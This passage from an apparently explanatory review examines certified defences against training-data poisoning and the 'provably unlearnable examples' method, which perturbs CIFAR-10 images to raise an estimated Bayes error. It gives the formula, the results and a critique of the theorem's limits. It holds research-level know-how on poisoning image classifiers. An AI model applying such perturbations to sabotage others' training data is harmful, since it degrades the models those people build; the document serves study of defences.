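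Levine and Feizi's certificate also assumes that each model depends only on the contents of its own partition. They therefore sort the images before training and fix the random seeds, so that the same partition always produces the same model. The existing code they adapted normalized every image with constants computed from the entire training set. One poisoned image could have changed those constants for all the models, so they recalculated them within each partition. Starting every model from the same pretrained network creates a similar problem, because the certificate doesn't cover poisons in that network's training data.

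Other methods make different assumptions. Rose and Oprea estimate the votes from a sample of models, so their certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. Their method also assumes that the attacker replaces images without adding or removing any. The exact results by Mohgaonkar and colleagues apply to infinitely wide networks and hold only approximately for real ones.

These certificates mostly protect a specially built ensemble or a noisy training procedure, not the single network that most people train. Sosnin and colleagues try to certify an existing training procedure without modifying it. At each training step, they compute a range containing every parameter value that any allowed poisoning could produce, and carry that range into the next step. The ranges can widen quickly, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that bounds of this kind can become useless within a few training steps, especially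 with more than two classes.

### Attempts to prove that data are unlearnable

Poisoners who make data unlearnable want the opposite guarantee, that no trainer can learn from the data. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) seek one through the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given distribution of images and labels. This error is above zero when images that look the same can belong to different classes.

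Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so they estimate the error from the data. For each image $x_i$, they estimate the probability of class $c$ from the labels of similar images:

$$\hat p(c \mid x_i) = \frac{\sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{1}[y_j = c]\, s(x_j, x_i)}{\sum_{j \ne i} s(x_j, x_i)}, \qquad \hat\beta = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_c \hat p(c \mid x_i)$$

where $s$ measures similarity. They then adjust the images within a bound of 8/255 to raise $\hat\beta$. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 0.06 to 0.25. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached 28.12% accuracy on clean test images, compared with about 95% for clean training data.

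The theorem guarantees only that $\hat\beta$ will not fall if the optimization takes small enough steps. The proof treats $\hat\beta$ as a smooth function, although the maximum over classes gives it kinks. For photographs, the similarity is computed from the features of a known network, a ResNet-18 in the experiments. A trainer whose network uses different features may be able to separate classes that overlap in the ResNet-18's features. The noise did transfer well to five architectures, with accuracies between 18% and 31%, but these results, too, cover only the trainers tested.

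A high Bayes error on the altered data also doesn't imply a high error on clean images. Suppose each image is a single number, between −1.2 and −0.2 for dogs and between 0.2 and 1.2 for cats. The owner moves every image 0.4 toward the other class. The classes now overlap between −0.2 and 0.2, and the Bayes error rises from zero to 20%. But a classifier that separates the classes at zero is still one of the best possible on the altered data, and it labels every original image correctly.

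Even if the limit carried over to clean images, a Bayes error of 0.25 would allow 75% accuracy, so the theorem can't explain the 28% in the experiment. Adversarial training raised accuracy to 74.5%.

The method's most useful result is that its altered images reduce accuracy even when mixed with clean ones. A model trained on half altered and half clean images reached 69.68% accuracy, compared with 91.16% when trained on the clean half alone. In the same test, earlier unlearnable examples had raised accuracy slightly. A trainer who could identify the altered images would therefore do better to leave them out.

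No alteration of a data set can guarantee low accuracy against every trainer, because a trainer can ignore the data and use a pretrained model such as CLIP instead. A proof of unlearnability must therefore limit what the trainer already knows, for example by considering only a fixed set of models that start from random parameters. Zhang and colleagues set no such limit and describe their data as harder to learn from regardless of the training algorithm.
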